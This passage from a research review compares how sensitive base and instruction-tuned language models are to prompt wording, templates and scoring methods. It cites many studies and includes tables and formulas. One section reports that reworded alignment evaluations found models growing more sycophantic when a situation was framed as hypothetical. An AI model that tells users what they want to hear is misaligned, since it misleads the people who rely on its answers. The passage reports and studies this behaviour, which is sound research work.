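Adding one worked example to the prompt can greatly widen the gap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues found that one example cut the base Mistral model's sensitivity to template changes from 1.22 to 0.20, but cut the instruct version's only from 1.46 to 1.39. With three examples, the instruct version was still at 1.10. The instruct version was about seven times as sensitive as the base model with one example, compared with about 1.2 times without examples.

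A worked example plausibly helps the base model by showing it which kind of answer to give. Given only a question followed by "A:", a base model may not answer with a letter. The effect on POSIX could be especially large because the team had the models generate five tokens on MMLU, so any text after the answer letter also counted.

It's less clear why the instruct version of Mistral gained so little. Tuned models can benefit. Llama-2-7B-chat went from 0.81 to 0.36 with one example, about the same proportional drop as its base model, which went from 1.12 to 0.51.

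Adding one example to the prompt can change which model varies less. On paraphrased MMLU questions without examples, the chat version of Llama-2-7B varied slightly less than the base model, scoring 0.14 against 0.16. With one example, the base model varied less, scoring 0.035 against the chat model's 0.064. Part of tuning's apparent benefit in tests without examples may therefore come from learning what sort of answer to give, which a base model can also learn from the prompt.

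This can't be the whole explanation, because Weber and colleagues always included worked examples and still found that tuned models were more consistent. But their study differs from Chatterjee and colleagues' in several ways, any of which might account for the different result. Weber and colleagues tested Alpaca, which has had no preference training, on entailment. Their templates reworded the instruction but not the question, and they compared answers instead of probabilities.

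### Rewording the question or request

Fierro and colleagues tested models on ParaRel, a dataset of factual sentences to complete. It covers 38 kinds of fact, with several wordings for each. For example, a model should complete "X was born in" and "X is originally from" with the same place. They measured consistency as the share of paraphrases that get the same top prediction.

LLaMA-7B had a consistency of 81.9%, and the ten tuned versions scored between 80.5% and 84.8%. The base model's score varied with the surrounding context by a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so Fierro and colleagues counted only differences larger than that. By this standard, six tuned versions were more consistent than the base model and the other four were about the same. In the other families, consistency rose from 75.5% in T5-XL to 80.1% in Flan-T5-XL but fell from 76.2% in Falcon-7B to 72.2% in Falcon-7B-Instruct.

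Another weakness of the ParaRel comparison is that the base and tuned models got different prompts. Fierro and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B either the bare sentence or the sentence after a phrase such as "Everyone knows that". They gave the tuned versions chat-style prompts with instructions such as "Please finish the sentence." They chose prompts natural for each kind of model, and they acknowledge the mismatch as a limitation. Some of the difference in consistency could come from the prompts rather than the training.

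Giving every model the same prompt could instead be unfair to instruction-tuned models, which have learned to respond to questions in a particular chat format, not to complete sentences. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, used the same prompt for every model to keep the comparison controlled. The researchers acknowledge the possible unfairness in an appendix, so they tested the 21 tuned models again with a question in each model's own format. A study of prompt sensitivity could test both kinds of model in both formats to show how much of the difference between them depends on the format.

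Fierro and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and each of the ten instruction-tuned versions on four classification tasks, then checked whether the models gave the same answers to paraphrased inputs. On average, LLaMA-7B did so 84.7% of the time and the instruction-tuned versions between 84.8% and 89.4%. But on WiC, the word-sense test, LLaMA-7B was more consistent than nine of the ten.

The evidence that base models vary less is clearer for open-ended requests. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests on the Alpaca dataset, all five chat or instruct versions were more sensitive to paraphrases than their base models. Sensitivity increased most in Llama-2-7B, from 0.25 in the base model to 0.66 in the chat model. Switching to a paraphrase typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of about 1.3 per token in the base model and 1.9 in the chat model.

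Some of these paraphrases are not quite equivalent. For example, one paraphrase of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" is "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A good assistant might answer the first by describing how much it knows and the second by explaining Buddhism. The team looked at only the first 30 tokens of each response, where such a difference would matter most. A chat model could therefore score as more sensitive simply by following instructions more closely.

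Loose paraphrases are unlikely to explain the whole result, because a few spelling errors, which usually leave a request's meaning intact, had a similar effect. On Alpaca, they affected the chat or instruct version more than the base model in all five pairs. For Llama-2-7B, for example, sensitivity to spelling errors was 0.15 in the base model and 0.25 in the chat version.

A more serious concern is that POSIX may penalize confidence. If a model gives its own response a very high probability under one prompt, that probability has further to fall when the prompt changes. Chat models could therefore score worse partly because they give their exact wording a higher probability, rather than because the content of their responses changes more.

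Preference training may also make models more sensitive, but later work by Chatterjee and colleagues on the training loss suggests that this increase can occur without it. They found that models with ordinary instruction tuning alone were often more sensitive than their base models. This was true of Llama-3-8B with every tuning dataset they tried. They measured sensitivity with POSIX on 5,000 open-ended requests with a mix of spelling errors, rewordings and changes of format.

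Base models also did well in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which asked models for opinions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, with about five paraphrases of each question. For each phrasing, the study took the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options and measured how far they lay from a central set of probabilities. Across paraphrases, the base models of the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Yi families were more consistent than their chat versions, except for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, whose chat version was more consistent.

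The paraphrases in this study seem better than those for Alpaca. The team read all the English ones, and among 657 questions on controversial topics they found and removed only three that changed the meaning. They also gave paraphrased questions to 81 people. The larger models, including the chat versions, were at least as consistent as these people, so the chat models' extra variation was not large by human standards.

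Like POSIX, this measure gives little weight to a change of answer if the model's confidence was low, but a lot if it was high. The study would be more informative about users' experience if it also counted how often the preferred answer changed.

Moore and colleagues also asked several related questions about each topic. They found that Llama-3-70B's chat version was very inconsistent about euthanasia but almost perfectly consistent about women's rights, while its base model was moderately consistent about both. The human participants were also much more consistent on some topics than on others. These related questions are not equivalent prompts, since someone could think that euthanasia is immoral but should be legal. Still, the results suggest that an average over many topics can hide large differences in how consistent a tuned model is on each one.

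### The comparisons side by side

The table below groups the main results by what changed in the prompt. Where there are two numbers, the base model's comes first, then the tuned model's. Lower spread, accuracy gaps and POSIX mean less variation, as do higher consistency and kappa.

| What changed | Task | Study and models | Measure | Result | Steadier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | MMLU, no examples | Fierro and colleagues: LLaMA-7B and ten tuned versions | Spread, points | 1.6 → 0.2 to 1.1 | Tuned |
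| Instruction wording | MMLU, no examples | Fierro and colleagues: Falcon-7B | Spread, points | 3.8 → 3.8 | Tie, near chance |
| Modal verb in instruction | SST-2, no examples | Leidinger and colleagues: OPT-30B | Accuracy gap, points | 16.9 → 0.6 | Tuned |
| Question, statement or command | IMDB, no examples | Leidinger and colleagues: OPT-30B | Accuracy gap, points | 3.0 → 18.6 | Base |
| Instruction wording | ANLI, with examples | Weber and colleagues: LLaMA and Alpaca, 7B to 65B | Cohen's kappa | Higher overall after tuning | Tuned |
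| Layout | 53 tasks, one or five examples | Sclar and colleagues: Falcon-7B | Spread, points | At least 9 on a fifth of tasks for both | No clear winner |
| Layout | MMLU, no examples | Chatterjee and colleagues: five pairs | POSIX | Llama-2-7B: 1.12 → 0.81 | Tuned in four of five |
| Layout | BBH, no examples | Chatterjee and colleagues: five pairs | POSIX | Llama-2-7B: 0.73 → 0.99 | Base in four of five |
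| Layout | MMLU, one example | Chatterjee and colleagues: Mistral-7B | POSIX | 0.20 → 1.39 | Base |
| Layout | MMLU, one example | Chatterjee and colleagues: Llama-2-7B | POSIX | 0.51 → 0.36 | Tuned |
| Question wording | ParaRel facts | Fierro and colleagues: LLaMA-7B and ten tuned versions | Consistency, % | 81.9 → 80.5 to 84.8 | Tuned in six of ten, others similar |
| Request wording | Alpaca, no examples | Chatterjee and colleagues: five pairs | POSIX | Llama-2-7B: 0.25 → 0.66 | Base in all five |
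| Spelling | Alpaca, no examples | Chatterjee and colleagues: five pairs | POSIX | Llama-2-7B: 0.15 → 0.25 | Base in all five |
| Question wording | Opinions | Moore and colleagues: Llama-2, Llama-3 and Yi | Divergence between answer probabilities | Usually higher after tuning | Base, except Llama-3-70B |

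## How much of the measured difference comes from the scoring method?

The scoring method can account for a large part of the measured difference. Strict rules for reading answers can turn small differences in a model's wording into large differences in accuracy, and a more flexible scorer often removes most of the variation in average scores. Some variation remains because models do change their answers to individual questions. Most studies that compare scoring methods tested only tuned models, so it's less clear how the choice of method affects the comparison with base models.

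### From an output to a score

Take the earlier question about which animal does not lay eggs, where the right option is B, dogs. Under four equivalent prompts, a model picks dogs every time but words its reply differently:

| Output | Exact match with "B" | Prefix match with "B" | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | correct | correct | correct |
| B. Dogs | wrong | correct | correct |
| The answer is B. | wrong | wrong | correct |
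| Dogs | wrong | wrong | correct |

Exact matching compares the whole output with the reference answer, usually after removing stray spaces. Prefix matching checks only how the output begins. If each prompt had the same effect on every question, accuracy across prompts would range from 0% to 100% under either method, even though the model never changed its answer to a question.

Both methods can also hide variation. If a model always replies in full sentences, exact matching scores it zero under every prompt, even if it picks a different animal each time. Prefix matching would count a reply as B if it starts with "B looks tempting" but gives A as its final answer.

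A judge is a second language model that checks whether the output matches the reference answer, given the question. It can match "Dogs" to option B, but it can also make mistakes.

Forced choice ignores the generated text. The scorer takes each allowed answer $c$, made up of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and computes its log-probability after the prompt $x$:

$$\ln P(c \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(c_t \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

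The answer with the highest value counts as the model's choice. This method always produces a valid answer, so it hides any failure to follow the requested format. It can also create variation between prompts. If a prompt tells the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", nearly all the probability for the next token should go to "I". The letters A to D might share less than 1%, and the most likely letter may not be the option the model would go on to name.

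Researchers also have to decide whether to rescale these probabilities so that those of the allowed answers add up to 1. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open-weight models with five variants of each prompt and found that this choice affected measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Replacing fixed rules with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether prompt sensitivity is a weakness of models or a product of how researchers score them. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the required reply format. The team scored all six benchmarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They also scored five of them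 with a conventional method, which was forced choice for multiple-choice questions.

The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under forced choice, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, so forced choice measured almost none of the model's knowledge with that template. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option", and several others ask for a similar opening phrase.

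The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. The table below gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means two templates give identical rankings and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Each row uses the same models for both methods.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
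| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, were only moderately stable even with the judge scoring answers. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the three commercial models were added to the four open ones. That may be because the commercial models are much stronger, and large gaps in ability keep a ranking steady even if each model's score moves a little.

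The results on MATH suggest that rule-based scoring inflates the variation only when the rules are crude. The conventional MATH scorer simplifies each answer and checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, and it measured about as little variation as the judge did.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under conventional scoring to 1.8 under the judge. Many comparisons of base and tuned models date from the same period as these models, so conventional scoring may have inflated the measured variation in some of them.

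It's hard to say whether this would have hurt base or tuned models more, because the team tested no base models. Rules for extracting answers from generated text may penalise base models, which often run on past the answer, while forced choice may penalise tuned models, which have often learned to start with a full sentence.

### What a judge can miss

A model's average score can stay steady across prompts even when its individual answers change, as with the shifting model in the earlier example. Hua and colleagues had three people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, using one model per benchmark. Their marks agreed closely with the judge's. But the models were right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond.

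Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability. That is reasonable for benchmark averages, but the figure also means that over a quarter of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once. The true rate of change could be higher, since a switch from one wrong answer to another isn't counted as a change.

Some of these switches may have causes other than wording. On MATH, the worked examples changed along with the template. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and film scripts, one template introduces every story as a tale from "a distant world or magical land", and another as a gritty tale of the city's backstreets. These introductions could reasonably change how a model interprets the same story slightly.

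The multiple-choice templates kept the question's wording the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when questions were reworded, only a minority of models consistently picked the same answer under every paraphrase.

A judge can also miss differences in the quality of open-ended responses, especially if it rates them one at a time. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small restrictions to 40 requests, such as a ban on commas. The restricted and unrestricted prompts aren't equivalent, but the experiment is still a useful test of the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses separately, the restrictions lowered the ratings by only 3.5% on average. When it rated the restricted and unrestricted responses side by side, the restricted ones scored 23.4% lower on comprehensiveness.

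The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the separate ratings combined four qualities and the restrictions may not have harmed all of them. But people who compared the responses without knowing which was which found a 27.0% drop in comprehensiveness, so the judge missed a real loss.

This could distort comparisons between base and tuned models. When GPT-4o compared responses side by side, the restrictions lowered the tuned Llama model's comprehensiveness rating by 25.9% and the base model's by only 8%. A judge that missed most of the tuned model's drop would probably also miss most of the difference between the two models. The risk is smaller for questions with a short reference answer, because the judge only has to check for a match.

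### Valid labels but different conclusions

The scoring method can affect the result even when nearly every output is a valid label. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was already instruction-tuned, to decide whether a product was relevant to an Amazon search. Each training run used one instruction, either E1 or E10. Choi then tested the models on ten equivalent instructions, including those two.

Choi scored their answers in two ways. Under free generation, a model produced up to six tokens, choosing the most likely token each time, and the scorer checked whether the output began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Under forced choice, the scorer compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two complete labels. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten instructions, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

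| Scoring method | Before fine-tuning | After training with E1 | After training with E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seems to increase sensitivity under free generation but not clearly under forced choice. Formatting failures can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the generated outputs were valid labels. Average accuracy was also almost the same under both methods, at about 67% after fine-tuning.

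One possible cause is that free generation picks the most likely first token, whereas forced choice multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a label. Suppose the first token of "Relevant" has a probability of 0.48 and the rest of the word is certain to follow. The first token of "Irrelevant" has a probability of 0.50, but the model completes the word only 95% of the time. Free generation would usually produce "Irrelevant", but forced choice would pick "Relevant", because 0.48 is more than 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The two methods should therefore differ mainly when the labels have nearly equal probabilities, and a new instruction can change which cases those are.

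The differences in the table are also small, at most half a percentage point. Choi's bootstrap tests of reliability cover the passage-ranking experiments but not this one, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

The measured difference also depends on which instructions are used for testing. After training with E1, the model's accuracy under free generation was 70.3% with E1 and between 65.7% and 68.3% with the other nine instructions. If E1 is left out, the standard deviation across the seed-averaged accuracies falls after fine-tuning, from about 0.012 to 0.008. For the version trained with E10, the standard deviation still rises when E10 is left out, but by less, from about 0.012 to 0.015. So part of the apparent rise in sensitivity is better performance on the instruction used in training.

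### Prose where the prompt asked for a label

Chat models often answer in conversational prose when they should give a single word or letter, which strict scoring penalizes heavily. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that rewording a request can trigger this failure. They gave five compact models 150 queries and five variants of each, at temperature zero, which is meant to remove random variation between runs.

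On tasks with a fixed set of answers, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label, even though the scorer looked for it anywhere in the text. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the set of allowed answers. This may overstate the failure, because it would mean that no response gave a wrong but valid label. Some of the variants also expanded on the original request, which could have led to longer replies.

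Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separated the choice of label from the format of the reply. They had eight instruction-tuned models sort 4,000 short news texts from the AG News dataset into four categories. The reply had to be in JSON with three fields: the category, a phrase of five to ten words copied from the text to justify it, and three shorter phrases that pointed to the category. They ran an original prompt and three paraphrases three times each.

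The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct depend enormously on what the scorer requires:

| What the scorer requires | Original prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON and no other text | 13.6% | 4.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Valid JSON somewhere in the output | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| All the rules for the three fields | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
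| Same category as with the original prompt | – | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Scoring for valid JSON would give a spread of 68 points. The strictest scoring method would give a spread of only 14 points, because the model did badly under every prompt. Scoring just the category would show very little change, though not zero: when Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, the category stayed the same in 97.7% of cases.

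The paraphrases may not be fully equivalent, which could explain why two of them caused so many failures. The original prompt and paraphrase 2 ask for a "valid" JSON object and say that the three short phrases must be a "list". Paraphrases 1 and 3 leave out both words. In Maiti and Chowdhury's example of a failure under paraphrase 1, Qwen chose the right category but left out the square brackets that JSON needs around a list.

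This doesn't account for every model. The share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's outputs with valid JSON fell from 94.7% with the original prompt to 27.8% with paraphrase 2, even though that paraphrase does say "list". With paraphrase 3, it was 96.0%. Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% throughout. Only Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's categories also seemed unstable, matching those from the original prompt at most 35% of the time. But its categories were consistent across three runs of the original prompt only 34% of the time, so rewording may not have been the main problem.

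These failures matter to a developer whose software has to read the JSON, even when the category is right, but they are poor evidence that a model has misunderstood a paraphrase.

### When the test setting decides the winner

Scoring is only one part of a test, and other choices can reverse a comparison between base and tuned models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report results for eight pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model did better in seven pairs, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight examples, each kind of model won four pairs, and no gap was larger than 7.4 points. Three of the pairs show the pattern:

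| Models | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular patterns in the prompt, but they sampled answers from the tuned and base models differently. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The base models began their attempts with different first tokens, so the attempts could differ a lot. The team sampled the tuned models' attempts at a temperature of 0.05, which makes them nearly identical, so the tuned models effectively had little more than one chance at each problem.

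The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, whereas a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. The JSON requirement may explain some of the tuned models' low scores. Four tuned models, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, scored between 67% and 70% without examples and above 95% with them. Models of such different sizes would probably not be equally bad at school maths, so a shared problem with the format seems more likely.

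The measured difference can also depend on the program that checks the answers. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one checker and by 0.8 with another. For Kimi-K2, the tuned version was 0.4 points ahead with the first checker and 0.4 behind with the second. Neither checker is fully reliable. One treated two ways of typesetting a quarter as different numbers, and both marked "C" wrong when the reference answer was "(C)".

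These results are about accuracy, not variation across equivalent prompts, but in a study of prompt sensitivity with the same set-up, a formatting problem could easily look like a difference between base and tuned models.

### Reworded alignment evaluations

Recent models are still sensitive to prompt wording when tested with more flexible scoring. A small experiment in 2026 gave 14 models, including frontier models, 26 differently worded versions of each prompt and used other language models to judge the responses. The prompts came from three alignment evaluations, which test for undesirable behaviour, in this case dishonesty, attempts to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

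The experimenters ran each original prompt 20 times to see how much the scores varied without any rewording. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores varied more with rewording than with repetition. The evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests. More capable models were not clearly steadier overall, and most kinds of rewording had no consistent effect across models.

The main exception was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which consistently made responses more sycophantic, especially in the less capable models. A hypothetical question arguably isn't equivalent to a real one, so this is weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than a change caused by a typo would be. The experiment used only seven original prompts and ran each variation four times, which is too few to tell how often rewording would change the result of an alignment evaluation.

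## Why can a tuned model repeat itself on one prompt yet change its answer on a paraphrase?

Tuning often makes a model much more certain of one answer to a given prompt. If a paraphrase leads the model to favour a different answer, it may repeat that answer nearly every time, just as it repeated the first answer under the original wording. If both wordings favour the same answer, the added certainty makes the model's answers more consistent across the two. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that tuning usually narrows the range of outputs from a single prompt, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether this narrowing makes models more sensitive to paraphrases.

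### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose someone picks one of several equivalent prompts at random, gives it to a model and samples an answer. Let $X$ be the prompt, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The law of total variance divides the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big).$$

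The term $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$ is within-prompt variability, the variance among repeated samples from one prompt, averaged over the prompts. The other term is the variance between prompts in the probability of a yes. Someone who runs each prompt only once, as Romanou and colleagues did, can't separate the two. The full version of their formula has a separate term for variation between runs.

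An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts can move in opposite directions. The log-odds of a yes, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are positive when the model favours yes and negative when it favours no. In the example, a base model has log-odds of +0.5 under one prompt and −0.5 under a paraphrase. Tuning multiplies all log-odds by six, so the model becomes much more confident but favours the same answers as before. The table shows the result for this pair of prompts and for another pair where the base model favours yes under both.

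| Model | Log-odds under the two prompts | Probability of yes | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Two samples match, same prompt | Two samples match, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.235 | 0.015 | 53% | 47% |
| Sharpened | +3, −3 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.205 | 91% | 9% |
| Base | +0.5, +1.5 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.192 | 0.010 | 62% | 58% |
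| Sharpened | +3, +9 | 0.95, 0.9999 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 95% | 95% |

When the two prompts favour different answers, sharpening leaves the total variance at 0.25 but raises the share due to differences between prompts from 6% to 82%. The sharpened model nearly always gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated and a different answer when it is paraphrased. When both prompts favour yes, the same sharpening removes almost all the variation.

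Multiplying the log-odds never changes which answer is most likely, so this kind of sharpening affects only sampled answers and measures based on probabilities. In a study that uses only the most likely answer, the base and sharpened models would give the same results. Fierro and colleagues' ParaRel scores, for example, are based on comparing top predictions, so pure sharpening couldn't have changed them.

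POSIX can change a lot because it compares the log-probabilities of a response under different prompts. In the illustration, when the more likely answer differs between the prompts, POSIX rises from 0.5 to 3, so switching prompts changes the probability of an answer by a factor of 20 instead of 1.6. When yes is more likely under both prompts and the model answers yes to both, POSIX falls from 0.27 to 0.05. The gap in log-odds grows sixfold in both cases, but two probabilities close to 1 can't differ by much. If the model happens to answer no in the second case, the log-probability gap for that answer grows from 0.73 to about 6.

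An open-ended request has many good responses, so the most likely one may well differ between two wordings. Sharpening could therefore help explain why Chatterjee and colleagues found higher POSIX scores in tuned models on such requests, although they didn't test this explanation.

### Sharpening and shifting

Tuning can also move a model towards the right answer under every prompt, and this has a very different effect on paraphrases. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, set out the mathematics for reinforcement learning. They use "sharpening" for concentrating probability on solutions that the model can already produce readily. The usual training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Its optimum is

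$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(y,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $R$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this formula adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of a correct answer, whatever the prompt. With $\beta = 1/3$, log-odds of +0.5 on one wording and −0.5 on another become +3.5 and +2.5. The probabilities of a correct answer are then 0.97 and 0.92, so the model will usually answer correctly on both wordings. This is the best case, since it assumes that training reaches the optimum for both.

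Preference training may instead multiply the log-odds, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling*. They propose that raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text, even when it is no better. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and checked whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality by the log-probability a base model gave each response, and estimated its weight in the ratings, $\alpha$, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

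If the reward includes $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is. Between two equally good responses, the last factor cancels, and training multiplies the log-odds by $1+\alpha/\beta$. The factor of six in the illustration would need $\beta$ to be a fifth of $\alpha$. It isn't safe to put the estimates of $\alpha$ straight into this formula, because they come from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the whole response.

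Together, the two formulas suggest that tuning should make a model's answers to paraphrases more alike when there is one right answer, but can make them differ more when several responses are equally good. This roughly fits the comparisons of base and tuned models, in which base models did best on open-ended requests. It doesn't explain why most of the base models were also steadier on BBH, where each problem has a right answer.

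### How much tuning narrows a model's outputs

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of options a model has for each next token. Their score is the exponential of the output's entropy per token, so a model that gives four tokens equal probability at every step scores 4. Tuned models usually scored two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response, tuning could lower the score from about 12 to 1.2, which is close to a single option per token.

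Both supervised training and preference training contributed. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised training lowered the score on a story-writing task by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, lowering the score by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also reports that responses to open-ended queries are already strikingly similar after the supervised stage.

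Other measures show the same narrowing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, using ten responses per question from each and grouping responses that share enough pairs of adjacent words. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per question, and the instruct model averaged 3.58. Some of the base model's groups probably gave the same answer as each other in different words.

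Tuning can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), tuning lowered the entropy of the models' answers on every benchmark, but a Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at 82.2%. That looks more like the model becoming surer of answers it already favoured than shifting towards the right ones.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of every possible answer to a prompt that asked for a random integer in a given range. With a range of 1 to 30, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly than its base model in all 15 pairs. The tuned version of Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of over 0.999, whereas its base model gave no number more than 0.06.

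A model that strongly favors one answer can also switch to another when the prompt changes. In Ansari's tests, Qwen3-1.7B picked 12 with a probability of 0.81 in an ordinary chat, but picked 15 with a probability of 0.99 when Ansari started its reply with "Answer: ". The request was the same, although starting the model's reply is a bigger change than most template changes. Ansari did not test reworded requests on a large scale.

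These results also show that tuning does more than multiply the base model's log-odds. That alone would leave the most likely number unchanged, but it changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. For example, 17 was the most likely number for Qwen3-1.7B's base model, but the tuned model almost never produced it. However, for several base models the most likely number was barely more likely than others, and they were given a different prompt with two worked examples.

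Differences in prompts are a common problem in this research. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that putting a request in a chat template lowers the entropy of a tuned model's output, so some of the apparent effect of tuning may come from the template. Base models may also look more varied because they don't follow the request. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), only about half of a base model's probability typically went to valid outputs when the prompt contained no examples.

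Narrowing doesn't always happen, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that outputs can be more varied than the data they should resemble, depending on the model and dataset.

### Repeated samples and paraphrases

Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate people answering a survey, treating each response as a random draw from a population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this assumption in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, generally taking 200 samples per condition at temperature 1. When they asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of its responses. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always answered A, and when they swapped the percentages, it always answered B.

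They also compared base models with their tuned versions on five requested distributions, such as a fair coin. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed probabilities. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo-2, it rose after supervised training, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

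The base models again had worked examples that the tuned models lacked. But Jang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the weights while keeping the prompt fixed. They added varying amounts of the weight difference between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B to the base model. The average probability of the model's most likely answer was 0.59 with none of the difference added, 0.85 with all of it and 0.95 with 125%. The prompt format therefore can't account for all of the narrowing.

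In the experiment most relevant to prompt sensitivity, Jang and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models five open-ended survey questions, on topics such as the most important problem facing the country and the respondent's occupation. They either repeated one fixed prompt, varied its whitespace and punctuation, or drew one of ten paraphrases for each sample. They then calculated the entropy of the 200 answers in nats. An entropy of $H$ nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among $e^H$ answers. The table shows five of the 20 combinations of model and question.

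| Model | Question | Fixed prompt | Whitespace and punctuation changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Most important problem | 1.26 | 1.36 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | City of residence | 1.84 | 1.51 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | City of residence | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | News source | 4.65 | 4.53 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Most important problem | 4.81 | 4.79 | 4.61 |

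On the most important problem, paraphrasing increased the variety of Qwen2.5's answers from the equivalent of about 3.5 equally common answers to about 19, while changes in whitespace and punctuation had little effect. Across all 20 combinations, paraphrasing raised the entropy by an average of 0.98 nats, compared with 0.01 for whitespace and punctuation changes.

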